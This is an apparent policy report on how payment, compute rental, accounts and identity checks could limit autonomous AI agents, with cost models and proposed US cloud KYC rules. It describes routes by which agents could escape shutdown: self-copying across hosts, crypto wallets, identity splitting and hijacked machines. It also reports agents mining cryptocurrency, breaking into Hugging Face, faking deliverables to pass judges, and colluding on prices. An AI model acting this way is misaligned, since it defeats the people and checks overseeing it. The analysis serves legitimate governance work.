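# Payment, compute rental and account creation as control points for autonomous AI agents

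## What an agent on open weights still needs from others

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account, and run in a loop so that it takes actions over many steps instead of answering a single question. The deployer is the person or organisation that starts the agent and is responsible for it. Many deployers don't run the model themselves. Their agent sends each request to the company that built the model, which computes the reply on its own machines. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that training produced, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model.

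An agent that runs on open weights doesn't need the model's developer, but it still needs a computer that somebody owns, and its work usually requires money, online accounts and other things that outside parties sell or grant. Many of those parties already check their customers for reasons unrelated to AI. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a supplier to establish who a customer is before serving them and to watch the account afterwards. Banks are a familiar example. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes financial KYC rules as tying transactions to identifiable persons to detect money laundering and fraud. A service becomes a control point, or chokepoint, for agents when they need it and so few parties supply it that those parties' checks can stop or limit an agent.

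### What release takes away from the developer

After launching a model, a company that keeps the weights private can still update the safety filters, revoke a customer's access, monitor usage or shut the system down (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights, which were downloaded over three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Withdrawing the file would have made the model harder to get but would not have affected the copies people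 already had.

A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the power to refuse requests. It can publish a content filter alongside the weights, but as Casper and colleagues note, anyone who runs the model can trivially switch the filter off. Refusals trained into the weights are only somewhat harder to remove. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training, and that one capable team can strip the safeguards and republish the result for people who could not have done the work themselves. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself publishes weights. It states that the standard measures for risky models (KYC checks on users, restrictions on inputs and outputs, oversight of where the model runs) all depend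 on the developer controlling the interface, which it no longer does after publication. A developer can still release a model in stages, as Z.AI did when it had vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, but that kind of control ends once the weights are public.

It is less clear how much this adds to the danger from autonomous agents in particular. Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. They also note that serving and modifying the largest open models takes considerable computing power and expertise. This matters for control points because fewer people can run a more capable model on their own equipment, and more must rent.

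### The remaining dependencies

The table sets out what an agent may need once it has the weights.

| What the agent needs | Who supplies it | Can the agent do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Cloud companies, smaller firms that rent out processors, owners of private hardware | No. A deployer with enough hardware can avoid the rental firms, but the model must run somewhere. |
| Electricity and network | Utilities, data-centre operators, internet providers | No, though these suppliers usually deal with the building or the host and have little view of the agent. |
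| Money | The deployer, customers, banks, card and payment companies, cryptocurrency services | Only while someone else pays its bills. It can do without a bank if its suppliers accept cryptocurrency. |
| Online accounts | Marketplaces, email services, social networks, code hosts, exchanges | Partly. Freelance work needs several accounts; some cryptocurrency trading needs almost none. |
| Phone numbers | Mobile operators and internet telephone companies | Often. Their main use is in opening and recovering accounts elsewhere. |
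| Domain names | Registrars, which sell names from central registries | Often. It needs one to run a website or mail service under its own name. |
| Legal standing | Legislatures and courts; in practice, a person or company that signs for the agent | It has none of its own, and can manage without until a supplier asks who the contracting party is. |

Every agent needs only machines, power and network connections. An agent with a sponsor who pays its expenses needs no income, and one that sells nothing under its own name may need no domain. But a check at one service can affect what the agent can get from another, since a marketplace may require a phone number to open an account, and a bank requires a legal person to accept a deposit.

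An agent has no legal standing of its own, so every formal route depends on people. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that legal systems do not recognise AI software as an independent actor and instead look to its developers, deployers or operators. It cites a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss a product liability suit against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on AI harms under English law also assumes that AI has no legal personality, according to the legal news service Out-Law. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) does consider separate legal personality for AI in England and Wales. Legal Futures reports several objections, including that developers could use an AI system as a liability shield and that letting software hold funds and assets is complicated.

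An agent can still act through a company that humans own. The check then has to identify the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the company or account. This is not always easy. Arbel and colleagues note that many US states let people form a limited liability company without disclosing who owns it. They want agents to operate through a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems run but whose human owners must be on record.

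Cryptocurrency lets an agent hold and send money without a bank. Whoever holds the secret key to a self-custodied wallet controls it, with no company in between. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) counts the ability to open accounts and move funds without registration or identification among the features of cryptocurrency that matter for AI. The same survey lists as a misconception the idea that a wallet lets an agent earn, spend and "survive" by itself. An agent has what the survey calls intelligence autonomy if it acts on its own perception and learning, and execution autonomy if others cannot easily tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet gives an agent neither kind of autonomy. It automates payment, so the agent can pay without waiting for a human to approve each transaction, but ordinary financial systems can do that too.

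*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, includes that absence of approval in its definition of an autonomous financial agent. The definition covers bank-like accounts and delegated payment credentials as well as cryptocurrency. An agent may meet the definition in full and still stop when an administrator turns off its server. The wallet means a bank can no longer refuse the agent, but whoever runs the machine still can.

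### Who stands behind the agent

What a check can achieve depends on the human involved, and proposals often group together situations that have little in common.

KYC can work as intended and still not limit the growth of an open-ended agent. Such an agent has a goal that is never finished, such as making as much money as possible. Its deployer may obey the law, operate openly under a real name, pass every identity check and pay the bills. Only a rule about quantity could limit this agent's growth. KYC does help a court identify whom to hold responsible, but Arbel and colleagues argue that a competent agent will sometimes pursue its goal by harmful means without asking or telling any human, and that liability deters poorly when the owner could not practicably have prevented the harm.

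Identity checks exist to deal with deployers who hide. These deployers may use false or borrowed identities, act through other companies, or look for suppliers who ask few questions. Legal penalties alone will not deter all of them. Qu and colleagues mention people who act from ideology, curiosity or malice, and Arbel and colleagues add those who live outside the court's jurisdiction or have nothing to seize. Whether identity checks stop them depends on how hard the checks are to fool and whether a laxer supplier is readily available.

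An agent may also have no active human operator. The deployer may have lost interest, lost control, or intended from the start to let the agent go, an arrangement that Qu and colleagues call "launch-and-detach". That leaves nobody to question or fine, and nobody to pass a new identity check. A supplier that periodically re-verifies its customers could therefore cut off an abandoned agent that a single check at sign-up would have let through for years. An openly run agent can also end up without an operator if its deployer walks away.

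Agents without operators may well be the rarest of the three for some time. Qu and colleagues compare ways of dividing the earnings when an agent makes copies of itself. A developer who shares one wallet with all the copies collects their income and can cripple them by withdrawing the money, but loses both the income and this control if each copy keeps its own wallet. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to come first, because developers want the income. Their forecast is based on incentives rather than deployment data, but it suggests that for now someone looking for the person who profits from an agent would often find one.

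### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can sustain its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, without ongoing human participation. They place it at the far end of a four-level scale.

At level 1, the agent is a tool that may carry out long tasks using accounts, computing power and means of payment provided by a human. The human can stop it by ending the process or revoking its credentials.

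At level 2 the agent holds and spends its own funds and is self-funding, meaning that its expected income covers its running costs. The paper identifies a control point at this level. The agent still runs on one particular host or through an account that someone opened under an identity check, so shutting down that instance disables the agent regardless of its balance. This finding agrees with what Allen and colleagues say about wallets, although one group is asking how agents might become independent and the other is correcting exaggerated claims that they already are.

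At level 3, the agent no longer relies on a single host. It rents more machines, transfers its keys, policies and memory to them, and resumes there. The agent then persists as a group of copies, which survives as long as new copies start faster than existing ones are shut down. At level 4, the agent also revises its own strategies, tools and code when platforms change their rules or a source of income ends, and it tests each change before using it.

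After level 2, the control point moves to the purchase, because each new copy needs a host that will accept the order. Since an agent has no natural-person identity to show a bank, Qu and colleagues expect it to depend on computing and model services that take cryptocurrency, and they name several that already do. How fast copies can multiply therefore depends partly on what those sellers require of customers, though when copies are spread over many hosts, one seller's refusal would not stop the rest.

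The paper answers the objection that cloud providers, platforms and governments will prevent such agents by arguing that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence". Execution can spread over several providers and countries, and cryptocurrency reduces the reliance on any one institution. As a claim about possibility, this is hard to fault, mostly because one permissive supplier anywhere is enough to make it true. But the paper reports no trial of its own and acknowledges that fully self-sovereign agents do not yet exist. It describes the nearest precursors as fragile because most depend on a single source of income, typically issuing novelty cryptocurrency tokens.

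The part of the claim about prevalence concedes a good deal to the other side, since a regulator would benefit if checks made such agents scarce. Qu and colleagues answer that rare agents can still be significant, and cite early malware and botnets, which began on the fringe and had lasting effects. If they are right, it matters how large any one agent can grow as well as how many survive.

### Stopping an agent and capping its resources

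Stopping an agent means ending every running copy and preventing a restart. At levels 1 and 2, a single host can do this. Stopping only some of a family of copies achieves little, because one overlooked copy with money can rent machines for the rest. A resource cap leaves the agent running but limits the money, computing power or accounts that the agent or its controller may hold at one time. An imperfectly enforced cap still has some effect, since an agent that gets past one supplier's limit may meet another's. A cap also requires no proof of wrongdoing, so it is suitable for lawful deployers of open-ended agents, while stopping is not. However, it permits any harm an agent can do with few resources, such as sending fraudulent emails.

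The first argument for a cap is that the alternatives are weak. One alternative is to inspect the agent's goals and intervene only when they are bad. Anyone can look at the weights of an open model, but Arbel and colleagues stress that nobody has much idea what the numbers mean. That leaves behaviour as the evidence, and two systems may behave alike while pursuing different ends. Another alternative is to enforce limits inside the model. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes legal ceilings on how much agency developers may build into their systems, by analogy with emission standards. Such a ceiling binds the developer but offers much less assurance about published weights, which a later user can retrain or connect to different software.

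Arbel and colleagues' resource constraint thesis is that an agent needs external resources (money, energy and above all computing power) whatever its goal, so controlling them gives leverage even when the goal is unknown. The thesis doesn't require that the agent fear anything or care about its survival. It applies especially to open-ended agents, because their goals set no point at which to stop accumulating resources.

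Arbel and colleagues put the thesis to a different use, however. They want agents to hold property through A-corps so that the threat of losing it in a lawsuit gives them a reason to behave, but they don't propose a cap on how much an agent may own. Their proposal and a cap both require the resources to be where a court or a supplier can reach them. Both also require a way to count AIs, the question in the paper's title. In the paper's opening story, a household assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies, and afterwards nobody can say how many agents took part. A cap per agent would encourage agents to divide themselves in this way. A cap per controller avoids the counting, but it works only if suppliers can recognise the same controller behind many accounts. The obvious way to evade it is to spread activity over several accounts (identity splitting,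 or a Sybil attack).

The software that agents now use has little support for such limits. *Agent Contracts* (2026) observes that current protocols cover how agents connect and work together, but not how much an agent may consume or how long it may run, and it proposes formal contracts that specify those limits. A deployer who wants to keep an agent within a budget could adopt one now. If the deployer is hiding or gone, the companies that supply the agent with services have to set the limits, starting with those that rent out the machines it runs on.

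## What an agent costs to run and what it can earn

An agent that runs on an open-weight model gets the model for free, so its main running cost is usually the machine. The size of that machine determines whether a deployer can use a gaming computer at home or has to rent a server, and therefore whether any supplier has the chance to check the deployer's identity. It also determines how much the agent must earn if nobody is subsidising it.

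### How much machine a model needs

Models run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. To run at a useful speed, the whole model has to fit in the memory of one GPU or of several linked together. A rough estimate is:

memory ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A byte is eight bits, so a model with 27 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each needs about 27 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Storing the parameters at 4 bits halves this, with some loss of accuracy. At 4 bits, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with about 120 billion parameters, needs about 60 GB, and a model with a trillion parameters, roughly the size of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5, needs about 500 GB.

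The rents in the table are for 30 days of continuous use at median prices for November 2026. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* collected these prices from cloud companies' public listings. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre GPU, and the RTX 4090 is an Nvidia gaming card.

| Model size | Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can hold it | Rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
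| 27 billion | 4 | 13.5 GB | One RTX 4090 (24 GB) | $346 |
| 27 billion | 8 | 27 GB | One H100 (80 GB) | $2,822 |
| 120 billion | 4 | 60 GB | One H100 (80 GB) | $2,822 |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | Eight H100s (640 GB) | $22,579 |

The GPU also has to hold the text the agent is working on, which takes more memory as the text gets longer. The 27-billion-parameter model at 8 bits leaves 53 GB free for this on an H100, and the trillion-parameter model at 4 bits leaves 140 GB free across eight H100s. At 8 bits the trillion-parameter model would need 1,000 GB and would not fit. Many of the largest open models use only a fraction of their parameters to produce each word. This makes them faster but doesn't reduce the memory they need, because the next word may use different parameters.

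A small model runs on equipment that many people already have at home, so an agent can use one without involving a rental company. The larger models need a server that few individuals own. A rule for rental companies would therefore first reach the agents that use the most capable open models, and those agents are probably the ones a regulator would worry about most.

Rental prices for the same chip vary widely. *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) lists H100s from $1.38 an hour on marketplaces and small clouds to $12.29 from the largest cloud companies. Google's list price for an eight-H100 server is $88.49 an hour, or about $63,700 over 30 days. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), also from IntuitionLabs, lists an eight-H100 Amazon server, booked and paid for in advance, at $47.757 an hour, or about $34,400 over 30 days. An agent's rent could rise eight- or ninefold if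 only the most expensive sellers accepted it, but the agent would lose nothing if those were the only sellers that refused it.

A listed price also doesn't guarantee that a machine is available. Sarı could confirm that the chip was available for only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of listings for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip, compared with 57% for the RTX 4090. Stock status was unknown for many of the other listings, so these percentages don't measure how many chips were free. But they suggest that an agent trying to expand quickly would have more trouble finding data-centre chips than gaming cards.

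Rents for recent chips have been rising. In Sarı's index, the median hourly rent for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though part of this may come from more powerful chips joining the group. SemiAnalysis, in *The Great GPU Shortage*, put the rise in H100 rents at 40% by spring 2026 and attributed it partly to demand for open models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5. Qu and colleagues describe the cost of running models as falling rapidly, which can happen even as rents rise because a more efficient model does more work in an hour of GPU time. They cite the developer MiniMax, which reports that its M2.5 model can run for about one dollar an hour in some configurations, or $720 for 30 days.

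Agents can reduce the cost further by sharing a server, which can answer requests from many of them at once. If 50 copies of an agent shared the eight-H100 server at the median price, each would cost about $452 a month. The number of machines an agent rents is therefore a poor guide to the number of copies it is running. An agent can also avoid renting a GPU by paying a hosting company for each request to an open model, but it then depends again on a supplier that can see its requests and close its account.

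### Renting compared with owning

A deployer who buys the hardware pays a large sum once and then only for power, space and repairs. The time it takes for buying to work out cheaper than renting is:

months to recover the price = purchase price ÷ (monthly rent − monthly cost of power and space)

Suppose, using illustrative round numbers, that an eight-H100 server costs $300,000 and that power and space cost $2,000 a month. Compared with renting, the server would pay for itself in about 15 months at Sarı's median price, five months at Google's list price, and 50 months at the cheapest marketplace price. A deployer who expects to run an agent for years might well buy, while one running a three-month experiment would rent unless there was some other reason to own.

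An agent might buy a server instead of renting one to avoid checks by a rental company, which could ask for identification, monitor how the server is used or turn it off. Owning is also cheaper than renting after the purchase. A gaming computer that draws half a kilowatt uses about $54 of electricity in 30 days at an assumed price of $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, so an agent running on it could cover its running costs with very little income.

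The deployer still needs the capital to buy the machine and somewhere to put it. An eight-GPU server can draw around 10 kilowatts, which is more than an ordinary household circuit can supply, so the owner needs suitable premises or space in a data centre. The police or a court can find and seize a machine at a fixed address. An agent that depends on a single owned machine remains at level 2 of the scale that Qu and colleagues use, because whoever controls the host can still stop it.

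An agent can multiply more slowly if it buys machines than if it rents them. An agent with $5,000 left over each month could save the first month's rent for another eight-H100 server in less than five months, and the new copy could start as soon as the seller accepted the order. To buy the server in the example, it would have to save for five years, and somebody would then have to take delivery, install the machine and connect it. A check on rented machines therefore can't stop a deployer with enough capital to buy a server from running an agent, but it can make it much harder for the agent to pay for more copies of itself from its earnings.

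### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues write the condition for a self-funding agent as:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is expected revenue over some period, and the right-hand side adds up the agent's costs over the same period. C_inf is the cost of running the model, C_tool is what the agent pays for outside tools and services, and C_cloud covers other servers and storage. C_tx is transaction fees, and C_retry is the money spent on failed attempts. If the agent rents a GPU to run its own model, that rent counts under C_inf, not C_cloud.

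A hypothetical agent does freelance work with a 27-billion-parameter model on one H100, which costs $2,822 to rent for 30 days. If tools cost $200, a small server and storage $100, transaction fees $50 and failed attempts $250, the total is $3,422. If clients pay $200 for each accepted job, the agent needs 18 accepted jobs a month to break even. With 20, it earns $4,000 and has $578 left.

If GPU rents rise by 40%, as SemiAnalysis reported for the H100, and nothing else changes, the GPU costs $3,951, the total becomes $4,551, and the agent needs 23 jobs to cover its costs. With the same 20 jobs, it loses $551 a month and stops when its savings run out. Anything else that raises the price has the same effect, including a deposit, a fee for unverified customers or a move to a more expensive supplier. Qu and colleagues suggest "economic frictions for fully automated participation" as one way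 to govern such agents.

An agent can cut its costs by renting a GPU only when it has work. At $3.92 an hour, a $200 job pays for about 51 hours on an H100. The agent could run a small program on a cheap server to look for jobs, and rent the GPU when it found one. Qu and colleagues make a similar point in answering the objection that self-sufficiency is too difficult. They argue that an agent only has to make a profit in one narrow area or during some periods. This lowers the threshold considerably, but an agent that gives up its GPU between jobs has to find another and pass any rental checks each time.

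The formula also leaves out competition, which limits what an agent can earn. Anyone can download the same open weights. If an agent does little more than run a public model, its clients can run the model themselves for the cost of the computing, and competing agents can offer the work for slightly more than that. This pushes the price down towards the cost, leaving little for growth. To earn more, an agent would need something its competitors lacked, such as regular customers, a good reputation, cheap electricity or a willingness to break the law.

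### Evidence from freelance work

The most detailed evidence on what agents could earn honestly comes from freelance projects. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers on the Upwork marketplace had already completed for pay, in fields such as 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the average price of a project as $632.60 and the median as $200. The professionals took 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5.

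Each agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Three human evaluators compare it with the professional's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. At the launch in 2025, the best agent, a commercial system called Manus, reached 2.5%. Nearly half of the failures involved poor quality, and over a third involved incomplete work, such as missing files or videos that stopped early.

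The rate has risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI, reported 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reported 41.3% for the newer Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These later figures come from a comparison published by Anthropic, which sells Fable 5.2, so they deserve more caution than the earlier ones.

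Some of the improvement came from better test conditions. In the original test, an agent could spend up to $30 on each project. In the later one, the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and the agent also had up to 24 hours, a GPU when the project needed one, and a second agent that criticised its work until it had improved it. The higher spending limit matters almost as much as the higher score when judging whether an agent can support itself.

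If Fable 5 succeeded equally often on cheap and expensive projects, it would earn roughly $100 per attempt (15.8% of $632.60). It would lose money if it spent its full limit of $150 every time, and would need to succeed on about 24% of projects to break even. On the same assumption, Opus 4.8 would earn about $53 per attempt, with a spending limit of $50. Most projects finished below the limit, so the real costs were lower, but real earnings may also have been lower if the successes were mostly on cheap projects. Fable 5.2, with a 41.3% success rate, would earn about $261 per attempt, which would leave a comfortable surplus if its costs stayed near $150.

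No client paid these agents, however. Scale AI's "dollars earned" figure adds up what human professionals had charged for the projects that an agent completed successfully, and a client might offer an agent less. The projects also came with a complete brief, and Scale AI left out work that required direct contact with clients. A real freelancer has to find customers, ask them what they want, deal with complaints and get paid. An agent whose work was usually unacceptable would soon have a reputation that kept new clients away.

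Such an agent might not know which of its work was unacceptable. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators and adjusted it until it matched their results for earlier models. On newer models, the judge was more lenient than the humans. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice. An agent that relied on similar checks would send clients a lot of work they would reject.

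Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has published two reasons for caution about high scores. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect practical usefulness to rise with scores on the index, but they consider its tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can take over whole professions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. However, a self-funding agent doesn't have to replace an employee if it can find enough self-contained jobs that it does well.

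All the leading scores also come from proprietary models. An agent that earned money using Fable 5.2 would depend on Anthropic, which could cut off its access. The results give some idea of what open-weight models might do if they catch up, but they don't show that an agent beyond any developer's control can earn this much now.

### Evidence from shops and other businesses

Vending-Bench 2, built by the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, tests some of the skills that the freelance index leaves out, including negotiation, planning and recovery from mistakes. An agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a simulated year. It chooses products, sets prices, orders stock and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, and it goes bankrupt after missing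 ten payments. The main score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

Andon Labs has also had agents compete with each other. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight model Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

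That is a good result for a vending machine but a modest one for an AI agent that has to pay for its own computing. At Sarı's median price, an H100 would cost about $34,300 for a year of continuous use, three times the winner's final balance. A single RTX 5090, a more recent gaming card, would cost about $6,300. The simulated business was small, so its profits may reflect the limits of a vending machine more than those of the agent, but an agent with little money would probably have to start with a small business.

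An agent that succeeds at freelance projects may still fail at running a shop. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Andon Labs' finding that Fable 5.2 did poorly on Vending-Bench. It placed small orders without bulk discounts, paid 40% more for its goods and had trouble with its memory. It also recognised the test and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It might trade more confidently in a real market, or it might be just as suspicious of real suppliers, in which case the simulation would be a fair guide. We can't tell which from the test, and this problem will probably get worse as models get better at recognising tests.

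In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent run a real shop. *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) reports that the agent could research suppliers, handle customer requests, set prices and manage stock. The first phase lost money because the agent made mistakes and customers could exploit its discounts. The second phase went better, but the experimenters had introduced a newer model, new instructions, extra tools and additional roles at the same time, so nobody can tell which of these helped. In both phases, people provided the business and decided how to change it when it went wrong. An agent without an operator would not have this help.

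A few agents have made money outside tests. Qu and colleagues mention a developer who said on LinkedIn that his agent had written and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. At that rate, the agent would make about $857 in 30 days, enough to rent a gaming card but not an H100. The figure covers only one week and comes from the developer, and a platform might well stop paying for posts at that volume.

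Truth Terminal, the best-known case, involves far larger sums. It is a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and a 2025 BBC headline described it as an AI that had become a "crypto millionaire". Qu and colleagues count it among the partial forms of self-sovereign agent that developers have built to make money. They don't say how much of the work people did, or how much of the chatbot's wealth came from earnings, gifts from followers or the rising price of tokens it held. Without that information, its wealth shows that an agent can attract a lot of money, but not that it could earn a steady income or manage without its developer.

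These results suggest that the best proprietary models may now be close to covering their costs on some kinds of freelance work. There is no comparable evidence that an open-weight agent has covered its own costs for months without human help. Qu and colleagues note that researchers lack a good test of this, because benchmarks rarely measure income and expenses together. They also warn that small errors build up over long periods of work, and that an agent's attempts to improve itself can damage skills it already had. They expect that an agent trying to maximise its income may find that spam or fraud pays better than honest work, but they don't estimate how much better.

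### When copies outrun takedowns

To survive the loss of its host, even an agent that covers its costs needs copies elsewhere. Qu and colleagues write the condition for a family of copies to persist as:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

New copies of an agent have to start faster than existing ones are shut down. How fast they can start depends on money, because somebody has to pay for the machine each new copy runs on.

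Suppose there are ten copies of the freelance agent from the earlier example, each with $578 left at the end of the month. Starting another copy takes a month's running costs, $3,422, so each copy can pay for about 0.17 of a new one every month, or one new copy in just under six months. If others shut down 10% of the copies each month, the number of copies grows by about 7% a month and reaches around 22 after a year. If they shut down 25% each month, fewer than four copies are left after a year.

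Higher GPU rents have a similar effect. If rents rise by only 10%, each copy has $295 left instead of $578, and a new copy costs $3,705. Each copy can then finance only 0.08 of a new one a month, which is less than the 10% that others shut down, so a family that was more than doubling in a year begins to shrink. With the 40% rise from the earlier example, the copies lose money and can't finance any new ones. When an agent's profit margin is small, a modest increase in the price of machines can slow growth as much as a large increase in takedowns.

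If each copy of a more profitable agent had $3,422 left every month, it could finance a new copy every month. To keep the total from growing, defenders would have to shut down as many copies each month as existed at its start. They would have little chance of doing this by finding copies one at a time, so a limit on how many machines one customer can rent would be more useful.

Chance also matters when a family is small. In a standard mathematical model of population growth, the birth–death process, each copy multiplies or disappears independently of the others. If copies start faster than they disappear, the probability that a family of n copies eventually dies out is:

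(λ_takedown ÷ λ_spawn)ⁿ

With the original figures of 0.10 and 0.17, a family that begins with one copy has about a 59% chance of dying out, even though the average family grows. With ten copies, the chance is about 0.5%. Early takedowns are therefore much more effective than late ones, since an agent that has just made its first copy may die out by chance, while one with dozens of copies probably won't.

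Real copies would not be independent, which could hurt or help them. If they all use the same hosting company, that company can close every account in a day. If they share a wallet, the remaining copies can pay to replace the ones that were lost. The example also assumes that there is enough work for every copy. Ten copies looking for 20 jobs each need 200 jobs a month, and as the number of copies grows, they increasingly compete with each other. Earnings per copy would fall, and growth would slow even if nobody took any copies down.

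### Computing power taken without permission

So far we have assumed that an agent pays for its machines. An agent that breaks into other people's computers avoids both the rent and any checks a seller would make. C_inf in the break-even formula then falls to almost zero, so the agent can break even on a very small income.

In a 2026 laboratory study, agents copied open-weight models onto machines that researchers had deliberately left vulnerable. This is evidence that agents can do the copying, but weak evidence of how often they would succeed on defended machines.

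Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported that ROME, an agent they were training, had used computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Mining turns computing power into money without a customer, employer or marketplace. It is rarely profitable on a machine rented at the market price, because if mining paid more than the rent, the machine's owner could mine instead of renting it out. But an agent that pays nothing for the machine profits from any amount it mines.

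In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. They were not trying to earn money or find somewhere to run permanently. They ran on OpenAI's own models, and the company stepped in and contained them. The agents used another organisation's systems without buying access, so no payment check could have prevented the attack.

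Most computers an agent could hijack lack the memory for a large model. The owner of an eight-GPU server is likely to notice unauthorized use, since each hour on it is worth $30 or more. Owners also have good reason to remove an intruder, so the takedown rate is likely to be higher on stolen machines than on rented ones. A rental company has no such reason to look closely at a customer who pays on time, unless the law or its own rules require it to know who the customer is.

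## Identity checks on rented computing power

In 2023, American cloud companies had no legal duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips, as Egan and Heim (2023) noted in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They proposed that the US government require such checks, modeled on banking rules that include duties to look more closely at risky customers and report suspicious activity.

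The following January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, published its own proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with companies that develop the most capable models, while BIS was concerned with foreign hackers who rent American servers and foreign developers whose models might help them. Neither proposal was aimed mainly at agents that run a finished model, but Egan and Heim mention them in a footnote about a hypothetical AI model that seeks more computing power to copy itself, much like a computer worm. They recommend checking that whoever rents the machines is a legitimate legal entity.

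### From sign-up to shut-off

The BIS proposal would require each US provider of "infrastructure as a service" to have a written customer identification programme suited to its size and risks. The term means rented processing, storage or network capacity on which customers can run software of their choice. The proposed rule, reproduced in full in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, would cover everything from a small share of one machine to a whole physical server, and would include free trials.

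The provider must first determine whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are "US persons", a group that includes citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone located in the United States. If they all are, the proposed rule imposes no further duties on the provider for that account. The provider can't rely on the customer's word alone, but the rule would require only "reasonable due diligence".

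A foreign customer has to supply their full legal name, address, the places from which they will use the service, an email address, a phone number and payment details, including the wallet address if they pay in cryptocurrency. The provider also logs the IP address and time of each visit to the account.

The provider must then verify the customer's identity before opening the account, using documents, other methods such as database checks, or both. It must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. BIS leaves the choice of documents and methods to the provider, so the quality of the check could vary a good deal between providers. Egan and Heim also propose that providers check company details against government registries and ask what the computing power is for.

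If the customer is a company, the provider has to look for its beneficial owners, whom BIS defines as individuals who exercise substantial control or own at least 25%. If a company has five equal shareholders, none of them reaches 25%, so the provider would have to work out who controls it. Because the definition covers only humans, the provider can record a company's one genuine human owner, approve the account and never learn that an agent makes all the company's decisions.

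Resellers complicate identity checks because they rent capacity in bulk and sell it to customers the original provider never meets. Under the proposal, an American provider would have to make its foreign resellers run equivalent identity programmes and give Commerce a copy of any reseller's programme within ten days of a request. If there was evidence that a reseller was not carrying out its programme, the provider would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

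After an account opened, providers would periodically confirm that customer information was still accurate, require customers to report new beneficial owners, and keep records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Once a year, they would tell Commerce how many foreign customers they had failed to verify, when they planned to close those customers' accounts, and how they would stop the same people from opening new ones. This last requirement could help against an agent that reapplies after being refused.

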